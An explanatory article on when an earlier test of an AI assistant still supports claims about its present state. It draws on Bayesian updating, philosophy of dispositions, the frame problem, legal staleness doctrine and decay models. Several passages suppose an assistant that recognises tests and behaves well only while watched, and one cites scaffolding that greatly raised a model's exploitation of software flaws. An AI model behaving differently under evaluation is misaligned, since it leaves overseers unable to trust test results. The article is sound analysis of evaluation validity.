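# Inferring a system's present state from past observations, and when earlier test results still count

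## What the inference is and what it assumes

An inference from past observation to present state uses an earlier observation of a system to support a claim about its state now. Most everyday trust in machines works this way. A pharmacist relies on a fridge because its thermometer read correctly last month, and a hospital relies on a diagnostic program because it did well in trials before the hospital bought it. Philosophers study what justifies the belief about the present, while reliability engineers study how long equipment keeps working. The inference matters for artificial intelligence because developers test a model before release and people then use it for months.

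An AI assistant consists of a language model (a program that produces text after training on large amounts of it) and the instructions, tools and filters that a company puts around it. Suppose that in January a team held 1,000 test conversations in which a tester tried to get an assistant's help with something harmful, and the assistant refused every time. In July someone asks whether the assistant is safe to rely on, but nobody has run the test again.

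### From the January result to the July claim

The natural answer, "Yes, it passed", combines three separate claims. The first is that the January result was correct, meaning that the assistant refused 1,000 times and the testers scored it properly. The second is that the assistant in July is the same system as in January. The third, which is what the person asking wants to know about, is that the assistant will behave well on the inputs it meets in July.

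Any of these can be true while another is false. The January result may be correct and the assistant unchanged, but July's users may write requests of a kind that no tester tried. If the company replaced the model in April with one that refuses more reliably, the assistant is a different system but still behaves well. The assistant may also behave well even if testers scored half the January transcripts wrongly.

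Getting from the January result to the July claim takes four assumptions, and each of them fails regularly in ordinary life.

1. The test measured the property of interest. A written driving exam measures knowledge of the rules, and someone who passes it may be unable to park.
2. The system has not changed in relevant respects. The MOT is the roadworthiness test that cars in the United Kingdom need once they reach a certain age. nidirect's *The MOT certificate*, a page on Northern Ireland's government website, warns drivers that the certificate confirms the vehicle's condition at the time of the test and does not mean that the vehicle is roadworthy for the life of the certificate.
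3. Operating conditions are comparable, that is, the mix of inputs, users, tools and surroundings, and how often each occurs. A swimmer who manages forty lengths of a heated pool may get into trouble in a cold sea.
4. Behaviour does not depend on being tested. A cook who knows the date of the hygiene inspection scrubs the kitchen the night before.

The assumption about change is called the persistence assumption. It holds that what was true of a system when someone observed it is still true, unless there is a known cause of change. For the assistant, this is less reliable than it seems, because a company can put a new model behind an old product name without announcing it. The assumption about testing is also unreliable, because a language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines this difference as a quantity to measure.

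Changing the test conditions can have a very large effect on results. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a class of software flaw. When Project Naptime gave the same model different scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its attempts), the model exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a smaller effect, with measured safety differing by as much as about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats.

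Whether Naptime changed the system or only the conditions depends on how the system is defined. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) reports that the organisation Humane Intelligence defines an AI system as the language model plus the building blocks that form the product users see. Naptime changed the system under that definition, but only the conditions if the system is just the model. The label matters little, but an assessor who compares only model versions will miss the change.

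### What a test result does to a probability

The state of a system is the set of facts that determine how it would behave now, including facts nobody is currently observing. An observation is a record of something the system did, in this case 1,000 refusals. Nobody reads the state directly, so assessors must infer it, and probability theory describes how much an observation should change their beliefs about it.

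The prior probability of a claim is the confidence someone has in it before the observation; the posterior probability is the confidence they should have afterwards. What carries them from one to the other is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

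Suppose the January team starts out thinking two possibilities equally likely: the assistant is sound and refuses every harmful request, or it is flawed and gives in to one in 500, at random. A sound assistant passes all 1,000 conversations with probability 1. A flawed one passes with probability (499/500)^1000, which is about 0.135. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.135, or about 7.4. Prior odds of 1 to 1 become posterior odds of 7.4 to 1, and the team's confidence that the assistant is sound rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

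That figure is simplified, because real assessors face a range of possible failure rates, and 1,000 conversations that resemble one another carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. But the arithmetic shows where the assumptions enter. If the testers' scoring method notices only one failure in ten, a flawed assistant passes the test with probability 0.82, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.2, and the team ends up at 55 per cent. If a flawed assistant recognises the test and refuses throughout, it is certain to pass, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the team stays at 50 per cent, however many more conversations of the same kind it runs.

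The 88 per cent confidence applies to the assistant as it was in January, facing the kind of request it received then. Extending it to July also requires probabilities for persistence and comparable conditions, which the test did not provide.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make the general point that a benchmark score is an inference, although evaluators often present it as a direct measurement. Most AI evaluations, they argue, tacitly borrow the oldest model in educational testing, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. Random error averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson think this picture is wrong for AI systems, whose results also shift systematically with the wording of the question, the settings and the context. They write the score on an item as

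φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

where θ is the underlying ability on that item, s(x) the effect of phrasing, r(h) the effect of settings such as the amount of randomness in replies, g(c) the effect of context such as the company's standing instructions, and ε the random error. More testing shrinks the influence of ε. It does nothing to g(c) if all 1,000 January conversations ran under the same standing instructions, because then the same shift sits in every one of them. If the company rewrites those instructions in May, the shift changes, and no amount of January data will reveal by how much.

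### Passing conditions and dispositions

"The server is up" describes a passing condition, which one look can settle for the moment. "The assistant refuses harmful requests" describes a disposition, meaning what the assistant would do if someone made such a request, and it can hold even when nobody is using the assistant. Both are part of the system's state, but a disposition is much harder to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) illustrates the puzzle with a glass, which can be fragile without ever breaking. Nothing in the glass's actual behaviour seems necessary for it to be fragile.

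Philosophers have found counterexamples to the simplest analysis of dispositions, which says that an object has a disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. On that analysis, we could test for a disposition simply by bringing about C and watching whether the object does M. The counterexamples apply rather well to AI.

In 1994, C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it finds it live, although it was dead until the test. A reversed version of the device makes a live wire go dead whenever someone touches it. The concern is that an assistant could follow this reversed pattern and behave well only when tested.

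A fragile glass in packing material doesn't break when struck, because the packing masks its fragility. A filter that blocks harmful replies could similarly mask a language model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. The team would record 1,000 clean conversations, even though the model would have complied in some of them without the filter. Behaviour can also suggest a disposition that isn't there. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but is within earshot of someone who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever it is struck. Similarly, an assistant that declines a request because it can't parse the language can look the same in the log as one that refuses on principle.

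Philosophers disagree about how to repair the analysis. Lewis tied a disposition to an intrinsic property of the object that would produce the behaviour if the object kept it for long enough. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple version and deny that the packed glass has a disposition to break when struck. They say it has a disposition to break when struck without the packing. Either account works for the July question, as long as the claim specifies which disposition it concerns. "The assistant refuses, with the filter on" and "the model refuses" are different claims, and only the second is useful if the company has removed the filter by July.

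Even when nothing interferes, a test reveals only part of a disposition. People could write endlessly many harmful requests, and each conversation tries one. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe test items as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so it matters how they were chosen. They found that 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks drew only on datasets that happened to be at hand, and another 27 per cent did so in part. Their example is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score would not predict how a model copes with large ones. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about security. A model that answers 60 per cent of a standard question set correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from that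 set, but real tasks don't come from the set.

The mix of items in a test matters especially when the test measures tendencies rather than abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that likes red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. Even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly between $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one, but it can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly if the blue pot holds $200. A system with the same preference can therefore pass one item and fail the other, so its overall score depends on how many items of each sort the test includes.

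Too much of a tendency can also be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model success as high within an ideal band and falling on both sides of it. January's test checked only one side, so an assistant that refuses everything, including requests for recipes, would have passed all 1,000 conversations.

Their experiments give some reason for optimism about sampling. Tendencies they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. However, they had deliberately induced those tendencies and measured them with easy multiple-choice items, and they tested whether the predictions held across tasks, not across months.

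### How seldom evaluators state the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for putting such assumptions in writing. It starts with how developers test for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try hard to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model succeeds, they hold it back. If it fails, they conclude that it is probably safe to release.

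That conclusion assumes that the evaluators thought of every relevant route to harm, that failure at the proxy task implies failure at the real one, and that the evaluators got the model's best performance out of it. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the concern is human misuse, but see no clear way to do so when the concern is a model acting on its own. They list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. Their list of ten, which they call non-exhaustive, does not include the assumption that the model in use stays the same as the model tested.

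Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justification for a high-risk system falls short, they think its development should stop. They also think nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions well, so this rule would take effect immediately, and a reader who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject it. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the rule, because a customer in July would benefit from knowing what the January team assumed.

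Bean and colleagues found that 78.2 per cent of published benchmarks define what they measure, although 47.8 per cent of the definitions are contested. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* says that many evaluators never clearly state what they are testing, which seems too harsh for published benchmarks. However, only 53.4 per cent offer any evidence that the benchmark measures what it claims to, and 16 per cent use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These benchmarks come from conference papers, which had to pass peer review. Companies' internal tests are harder to examine, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems.

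Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, suggest a format they call an evaluation contract. The evaluator starts with the claim somebody wants to make and works back to the evidence it needs: which property, over how many opportunities to fail, in which conditions, and who recorded the events and how. Their example is self-driving cars, where people came to use California's reports on test vehicles as a safety ranking, although nobody had designed them for that. The contract is so far only a concept, and they haven't tried it on a live system. Still, the January team would have to write down something like "refuses harmful requests from adult users, in English, with the filter on", and a school with pupils who write in Polish could see that the result doesn't cover those pupils.

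Current reporting falls far short of that. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to rerun the test. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of those details on average and developers supplied none. Without these details, someone who repeats a test in July and gets a different score can't tell whether the system has changed or only the test settings.

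Reuel and colleagues' scheme also has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, or whether a newer version has replaced it. The field was empty in every record, probably in large part because it is new and voluntary, and no software fills it in automatically.

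## Assuming that nothing has changed

Everyone who relies on the January test in July uses the persistence assumption, mostly without noticing. A computer program has only the rules it is given, so when researchers began writing programs that reason about actions in formal logic, they had to state the assumption explicitly, which proved surprisingly hard.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty in 1969. In their notation, the situation calculus, each action takes the world from one situation to the next. A fact that can differ between situations, such as whether a lamp is on, is called a fluent. They tried to prove that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. The proof failed because their premises didn't guarantee that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to add that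 as a premise.

A premise that an action leaves something unchanged is a frame axiom, and the frame problem is that a realistic description needs a huge number of them. *Deriving Procedural and Warning Instructions from Device and Environment Models* puts the number at around 2 × A × F for A actions and F fluents. A world with only 50 actions and 200 fluents would need about 20,000 frame axioms.

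McCarthy later proposed a single rule to replace them all. If a fact holds before an event, and the fact is not abnormal with respect to that event, then it still holds afterwards. He combined the rule with a technique called circumscription, which treats a case as abnormal only if the other premises require it. For example, falling asleep is abnormal with respect to being awake, but eating breakfast is not unless somebody states that it is.

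Conclusions reached this way are provisional. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who normally meets an adviser on Thursdays. The student expects to meet the adviser next Thursday, but stops expecting this after learning that the adviser will be out of town.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, found that McCarthy's rule fails on a small example with a person, a gun and four premises.

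1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun kills them, and this is an abnormality: being alive does not persist through it.
4. Every fact persists through every event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

Someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots another person. If we reason forwards in time, we conclude that the target stays alive while the gun is being loaded, the gun stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills the target.

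But the same premises also allow reasoning backwards from the end. Suppose the target is still alive after the shot, since facts normally persist. By premise 3, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which makes the wait the abnormal event.

| | After loading | After waiting | After the shot | Abnormality |
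|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead, gun loaded | the shot ends a life |
| Rival history | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive, gun unloaded | the wait unloads the gun |

Circumscription discards a history only if another history has some of the same abnormalities and no others. Every history has at least one abnormality, because if nothing abnormal happened before the shot, the gun would still be loaded and the person alive, and premise 3 would make the shot an abnormality. The two histories have one abnormality each, and these are different, so circumscription keeps both. A conclusion follows only if it is true in all the remaining histories, so hardly anything follows about the time after the shot except that the person is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in two other logics of default reasoning, so the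 problem was not specific to circumscription.

The same ambiguity can arise with the assistant. Suppose its underlying model normally answers whatever users ask, the company switched on a filter in January, and a harmful request arrives in July. Either the filter is still on and blocks the answer, or the filter has lapsed and the answer goes out. Each history contains one exception, the blocked answer in the first and the lapsed filter in the second, so we can't choose between them by counting exceptions.

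Yoav Shoham proposed preferring histories in which the abnormalities come as late as possible. This selects the expected outcome, since the shot comes after the wait. It also makes facts last forever unless something contradicts them. Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

Henry Kautz raised another difficulty in 1986. A driver parks a car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. Assuming that changes happen as late as possible leads to the odd conclusion that the thief took it just before the driver returned. A team that repeats the January test in July and sees the assistant fail would make the same mistake if it dated the change to July and treated everything between February and June as safe.

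Hanks and McDermott conclude that the preference among histories is the real theory of the reasoning, that it needs its own justification, and that writing it in logic adds little.

### Listing the causes of change

Raymond Reiter's solution, from 1991, replaces the preference for few changes with a list of causes. He gives each fluent a successor state axiom. As *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) explains it, a fact holds after an action if the action makes it true, or if it already held and the action is not one of those that make it false. For a fluent F, an action a and a situation s:

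F holds after a ⟺ γ⁺(a, s) or (F holds in s and not γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ for the conditions under which it makes F false. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading, or if the gun was loaded before and the action was not unloading. Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun stays loaded, which rules out the rival history. The person is alive after an action if they were alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun.

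This works only under a completeness assumption. According to *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, the stated causes must cover all the conditions under which an action can make the fact true or false. Brachman and Levesque (2005) also list as a limitation of the basic situation calculus that it allows only known actions, with no hidden outside events. So Reiter's method justifies "nothing has changed unless there is a known cause" by assuming that the reasoner knows every cause and every occurrence of it. A customer who wanted such an axiom for "the filter is on" would need a list of the engineers who can switch it off, the licence that can expire and the server that can fail, and a record of whether any of this had happened. The customer has almost none of this information, though the company might have most of it.

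Some actions are also difficult to describe this way. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* points out that if an action has uncertain outcomes, it may be hard to know when it changes a fact. Further training of a language model is surely such an action.

The assumption is harder to apply when actions have indirect effects. *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)* (McIlraith, 1997) describes a power plant in which a pump fills a header that supplies the boiler. Water enters the header if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply work. A rule that keeps as many facts unchanged as possible permits three outcomes when an operator turns on the pump: water enters the header, the power supply breaks, or the pump breaks. In the last two, the header stays dry only because a working component has broken.

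McIlraith removes the unwanted outcomes by reading the constraint in only one direction, from the working machinery to the water. Her procedure requires a system in which no effect loops back to its own causes, which is why the title includes "sometimes". For the assistant, a change to the standing instructions that is meant to shorten replies might indirectly make refusals rarer, and someone who looked for changes to the refusal rules would find none.

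A reasoner who can't list every event can still allow for unknown ones. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes models in which nature or other people trigger events that the reasoner doesn't know about. The reasoner can keep a set of possible states and work out what each could become. If an unseen event may have switched off the filter, the set grows from {on} to {on, off}, and only an observation can shrink it again. A customer making a decision in July also needs to know how probable each state is, which depends partly on how long ago anyone checked the filter.

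### Persistence as a reason that can be overridden

Pollock, in *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, treats the fact that something was true earlier as a defeasible reason to believe it is true now, meaning a reason that is good enough unless something overrides it. This approach requires less than complete knowledge of causes. His example is a robot that has to read two meters but can look at only one at a time. After turning to the second meter, it needs some basis for a belief about what the first one now reads.

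Pollock argues that the robot can't learn from experience alone which facts last. To find out whether a property is stable, the robot has to examine the same object twice, and it recognises the object largely by its perceptible properties. If these all fluctuated wildly, the robot could never tell that it had found the same object again. It therefore has to start with a general presumption of stability, which experience can then refine. People make a similar presumption when they recognise an assistant by its product name.

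The presumption has to weaken with time, or it can't handle conflicting observations. Pollock's program, OSCAR, receives observations that an object looks red at time 1 and blue at time 30, and must infer its colour at time 50. If both colours had equal support, they would tie. Because the red observation is older, its support has dropped to 0.904, against 0.960 for blue, so OSCAR concludes that the object is blue.

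Pollock also shows that some statements should not be carried forward, and his argument applies to tests of a filtered assistant. Suppose the filter blocked harmful requests in January and the company removed it in May. The statement "either the filter blocks harmful requests or the model refuses them" was true in January. If an assessor assumes in July that it is still true, and knows that the filter no longer blocks anything, the assessor will conclude that the model refuses harmful requests. But nobody has any evidence about the model. The either-or statement was true only because of the filter, so it should not be carried forward once the filter is gone. An assessor who remembers only that "the assistant was safe" could easily make this mistake. Pollock admits that he has no general theory of which statements can be carried forward.

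### The parked car

Even when nothing has changed, a person who assumed so may not have known it. Jonathan Vogel, in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990), imagines a driver who parked a few hours ago on a side street in a big city and clearly remembers where. Most of us would say that the driver knows where the car is. But thieves take hundreds of cars in American cities every day, and many people feel that the driver doesn't know that this one hasn't been stolen.

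These two judgements are hard to reconcile, because if the car is on Avenue A, no thief has driven it away. The relevant principle is closure. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles*, if someone knows one thing, correctly deduces a second from it and believes the second on that basis, then they know the second too.

Fred Dretske rejected closure. His example is a visitor who sees zebras at the zoo. He says the visitor knows that they are zebras but doesn't know that they aren't cleverly disguised mules, which would look the same. *Is Knowledge Closed under Known Entailment?* (2014) mentions his further argument that closure fails for other mental states, such as regret. Someone can regret buying a faulty car without regretting having bought a car. Robert Nozick reached a similar position by requiring that, for a belief to count as knowledge,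 the person would not hold it if it were false. The driver's belief that the car hasn't been stolen fails this requirement, because the driver would still believe the car was safe after a theft. On these views, the driver has to say "I know that my car is on Avenue A, but I don't know whether someone has driven it away", which sounds close to a contradiction.

Vogel defends closure. He thinks the zoo visitor knows that the animals aren't disguised mules, because the visitor knows how zoos work and how much trouble the disguise would be. Without that background, the visitor wouldn't know that they were zebras either. Someone driving through ranchland who sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen may see it just as clearly, but has much less reason to be sure it's a zebra.

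He concedes that car theft is harder to deal with, and compares it to a lottery. A ticket holder doesn't seem to know that the ticket will lose, however long the odds. Winning would be unlikely but not abnormal, statistics give some reason to think any given ticket might win, and nothing distinguishes this ticket from the others. Roughly the same is true of a parked car and the chance that it will be stolen.

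A sceptic can keep closure by denying that the driver knows where the car is, but then people know very little about anything they aren't currently looking at. Contextualists think the standard for "knowing" rises when somebody mentions theft, so the driver can truthfully claim to know before the conversation turns to thieves, but not after. In *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory*, Vogel (1999) argues against a related family of views, on which the requirements for knowledge are limited and depend on context. He thinks they fail both as an answer to the sceptic and as an account of what we know.

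The person asking about the assistant in July doesn't need to settle this dispute. Whether the assistant resembles a lottery ticket matters more. Companies update their products routinely, so a change would not be abnormal, and a customer often has no evidence that this product is an exception. Such a customer can still think the assistant is probably unchanged, but needs better evidence before claiming to know it. The driver could get such evidence from an alarm that messages the driver's phone if anyone moves the car.

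### "I would have heard"

When an alarm works, its silence is evidence that nothing has set it off. Sanford Goldberg examined this kind of reasoning in a 2011 essay, *If That Were True I Would Have Heard about It by Now*. Someone who has not heard that a head of state has died can reasonably believe that the leader is alive, even without a report saying so, because they rely on other people to cover such events.

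A lack of news justifies assuming that nothing has changed only if someone could notice a change and would be willing to report it, and the report would reach the person making the assumption. Enough time must also have passed for all this to happen. These conditions are met within hours for a head of state, but may not be met within a year for a distant cousin.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly silence suggests that the model is unchanged. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the company has replaced the model since January. An outside group would notice a replacement with probability 0.9, the group would publish its finding with probability 0.8, and the customer would see the publication with probability 0.9. The customer would therefore hear of a replacement with a probability of about 0.65, the product of the three, and hear nothing with a probability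 of about 0.35. If there was no replacement and nobody spreads false reports, the customer is certain to hear nothing. The ratio is 1/0.35, or about 2.8, so silence raises the customer's confidence that the model is the same from 70 to 87 per cent.

If each of the three probabilities is 0.5, confidence rises only to 73 per cent. When nobody outside is watching and the provider does not announce changes, the ratio is 1, so silence gives no evidence about whether the system has changed.

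### How courts treat old facts

Courts often have to decide whether something proven at one date was still true at another. The Indian Evidence Act of 1872 includes a clear version of the presumption they use. A court may presume that a thing still exists if it has been shown to exist within a period shorter than such things usually last. That period depends on the kind of thing. A stone bridge proven to exist last year is presumably still there, but a bonfire is not. The other side can always bring evidence of a change.

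In R v Lumley, an English bigamy case of 1869, the question was whether a woman's first husband had still been alive when she married again. The judges refused to apply a fixed presumption that life continues and left the inference to the jury. They explained that if he had been in good health the day before the second marriage, the inference that he was still alive would be very strong, but if he had been dying, a jury would probably not draw it. The gap is one day in both cases, so the difference in the inference comes from his condition when last seen.

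American law on search warrants is stricter, because police need probable cause at the time of the warrant. Courts call information stale if it no longer supports the belief that the evidence is still there. In Sgro v. United States (1932), an official issued a warrant to search a hotel for illegal alcohol, but agents did not use it within the ten days allowed by law. Three weeks after the original date, he changed the date and reissued it. The Supreme Court held that this amounted to a new warrant, which needed fresh proof.

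There is no fixed age at which information goes stale. In Andresen v. State (1975), a Maryland appeals court considered a search of a lawyer's offices for documents about a property fraud, about three months after the transactions. It held that the calendar was only one consideration, and looked at four others:

- **The crime:** a chance encounter leaves less behind than a continuing conspiracy.
- **The suspect:** someone settled in one place is easier to find there again than someone who keeps moving.
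- **The object:** people use up or pass on some things and keep others for years.
- **The place:** a secure base is likelier to hold evidence later than a spot somebody used once.

The court contrasted a half-smoked marijuana cigarette in an ashtray, which may be gone after the next day's cleaning, with a body buried in a cellar, which may still be there thirty years later. The United States Supreme Court upheld the search in 1976 and noted that it was reasonable to expect a business to keep such records for at least three months.

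These considerations apply fairly well to AI. A stored copy of a model is likely to stay the same if nobody edits it, but a company may rewrite the assistant's standing instructions every week. The same January test can therefore support a July claim about the stored model and be out of date for the assistant built on it.

### When the assumption is reasonable

It is reasonable to assume that a fact still holds if facts of that kind usually last longer than the time since the observation, if the reasoner knows the main causes of change and has some way of learning when they occur, and if a mistake would do little harm compared with the effort of checking again. The driver on Avenue A can walk back to the car on this basis. A hospital would need more before relying on the January test for its patients.

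Even then, watching for an event will not reveal every way the assumption can fail. Several small edits, each too minor to report, may together make the assistant much less likely to refuse. A company that knows the inspection date can also wait until afterwards to make a change it expects the inspectors to dislike, so a lack of changes before the test is weak evidence that there were none in the weeks after it.

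Repeated citation can also hide how old the evidence is. A July report may cite a May report that cites the January test, just as the official in Sgro put a new date on an old warrant. The relevant date is the day somebody last observed the system.

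## How support weakens as time passes

Logicians first wrote the persistence assumption as all or nothing, with a fact holding until something changes it. Someone asking about the assistant in July needs a figure for how much of the confidence from January remains.

### A survival function in place of a rule

*Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) describes a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can be fairly sure the newspaper won't be there on the next trip, but can't predict what will remove it or when. A program that keeps every fact until it can predict a contrary event will therefore still record the newspaper as being on the train.

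They replaced the single rule with a separate one for each kind of fact. Each contains a survival function, which gives the probability that the fact has lasted without a break for a time t. The simplest is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here λ is the change rate, the expected number of relevant changes per unit of time. The formula follows from assuming that a change is equally likely in every short interval, however long the fact has already lasted.

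Their program managed a simulated factory and had to decide which client's truck to load before the driver lost patience and left. In one of their examples, the probability that a truck is still at the dock falls by 5 per cent every 15 minutes. After an hour the probability is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so λ, the rate at which trucks leave, is about 0.2 an hour. Drivers wait an average of 1/λ, or about five hours, and half the trucks have gone after ln(2)/λ, or about three and a half hours.

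The program recorded how long earlier trucks had stayed and estimated its rates from those times. It used the average stay as the half-life, which makes the estimated rate about 30 per cent too low if the stays follow this formula.

Dean and Kanazawa also thought the curve had the wrong shape for many processes, because it falls fastest at the start. Most drivers wait for a while, and then many leave at around the same time. With the exponential curve, the program could have a newly arrived truck loaded before one that had been waiting longer. They added an initial delay during which the probability stays at 1. An assistant whose company replaces the model every six months would need a similar correction.

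### A system that can recover

A survival function gives the chance that a good state has lasted without a break. The person asking in July wants to know whether the assistant is good now, and a company may introduce a fault in March and repair it in May. Suppose the system goes from good to bad at rate λ and from bad to good at rate μ. If p is the probability that it is good, then in a short time dt

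change in p = μ(1 − p)dt − λp dt

The two terms balance when p equals π = μ/(λ+μ). This is the base rate, the share of the time that the system spends in the good state over the long run. Anywhere else, p moves towards π, and the gap shrinks exponentially:

p(t) = π + (p₀ − π)exp(−(λ+μ)t)

where p₀ is the probability that the system was good just after the test.

In this example, λ = 0.4 and μ = 0.6 a year, so the base rate is 0.6. These rates are invented, though researchers have measured how often some AI services change. We also assume the test makes no mistakes, so p₀ is 1 after a pass and 0 after a failure.

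| Time since test | Good without a break since a pass | Good now, after a pass | Good now, after a failure | Likelihood ratio of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| 1 year | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.1 |

The likelihood ratio for the claim that the system is good now starts out infinite, because a system that was bad when tested could not have passed, and falls towards 1 over time. After three years, someone who knows about the pass should be 62 per cent confident that the system is good, compared with 60 per cent for someone who has never heard of the test.

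So support for the claim decays to the base rate. An old pass isn't evidence of a fault, and an old failure goes out of date in the same way. The older the test, the more the answer depends on the base rate, which an assessor has to get from another source, such as the share of similar assistants that pass when checked. If nobody ever repairs faults, μ is 0, so the base rate is also 0 and the formula becomes the survival function again.

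A better test helps for a limited time. The January team was 88 per cent confident that the assistant was sound. With p₀ = 0.88 and the same rates, that confidence falls to 77 per cent by July. If the team had run a much longer test and reached 99 per cent, the July figure would be 84 per cent. After three years, the two confidence figures would differ by less than one percentage point.

### Scores that drift

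Many results are scores, which can creep up or down instead of switching between good and bad. The simplest model is a random walk, in which every month adds a small random change that is independent of the others. Independent errors combine through their variances, the squares of their standard sizes:

variance now = variance of the test + monthly drift variance × months

Suppose the assistant scored 80 out of 100 in January, with a standard error of 2 points, and its true score changes by an independent random amount each month, typically 1 point. After four months the drift is typically 2 points rather than 4, because some of the monthly changes cancel out. After a year the variance is 16, with 4 from the original test and 12 from drift, so the standard error is 4 points. The approximate 95 per cent range for the true score has widened from 76–84 to 72–88.

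The team could have halved its January error by asking four times as many questions, but that would have reduced the error a year later only from 4 points to 3.6. Most of the uncertainty about a year-old score comes from the drift, so the extra questions would have been a poor use of money unless somebody needed the January score itself.

A random walk is a reasonable model only for a while, because nothing in it pulls the score back and the predicted error keeps growing until it covers the whole scale. If the company corrects the assistant whenever its score strays too far, the error levels off and the best estimate returns to the assistant's usual score, much as p returns to π. A steady decline would cause a larger error than the formula predicts, since losing 1 point every month adds up to 12 points in a year.

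### Predict, then update

An old result can still contribute after a new test. Bayesian filtering is a general method for combining old and new observations of a changing system. It repeatedly predicts how belief about the system should have changed since the last observation, then uses the new observation to update that prediction by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the January score was 80 and a new test a year later gives 74, again with a standard error of 2. The prediction step leaves the estimate at 80 but raises its variance from 4 to 16. The update weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the new score counts four times as much as the old one. The combined estimate is 75.2, with a standard error of 1.8. Someone who ignored the drift would weight the two tests equally and get 77 with a standard error of 1.4, making the estimate too high and its standard error too small.

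The same steps apply to the question of whether the assistant is sound or flawed. By July, confidence that it is sound has fallen from 88 to 77 per cent. If the team then runs 300 conversations, a flawed assistant that gives in to one request in 500 would pass with probability 0.55. A clean result would raise confidence to 86 per cent, so a test less than a third as long as the first would recover most of the lost confidence.

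Robots face this problem whenever they return to a room they have mapped. Rosen, Mason and Leonard (2016), in *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments*, point out that a robot can't delete a chair from its map just because its detector fails to find it, since detectors make mistakes. Their persistence filter gives the probability that the chair is still there. It needs a survival function S, the probability M that the detector misses a chair that is present, and the probability F that it reports a chair that is gone.

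1. **Predict.** If the last observation was at time t₁ and the next is at t₂, multiply the probability p that the chair is there by S(t₂)/S(t₁), the chance that it survived the gap.
2. **Update after a detection.** Replace p with p(1−M) / [p(1−M) + (1−p)F].
3. **Update after a failure to detect.** Replace p with pM / [pM + (1−p)(1−F)].

Suppose chairs in an office have a half-life of one week and the detector is wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction. If a robot was certain a chair was there and returns a week later, the probability that the chair is still there is 50 per cent before the robot checks. If the detector finds nothing, the probability drops to 10 per cent, and a second independent failure lowers it to about 1 per cent. If the robot had been away for only an hour, the probability would still be 96 per cent after one failure, because a detector error would be far more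 likely than a removal. The time since the last observation therefore also affects how to interpret the next one.

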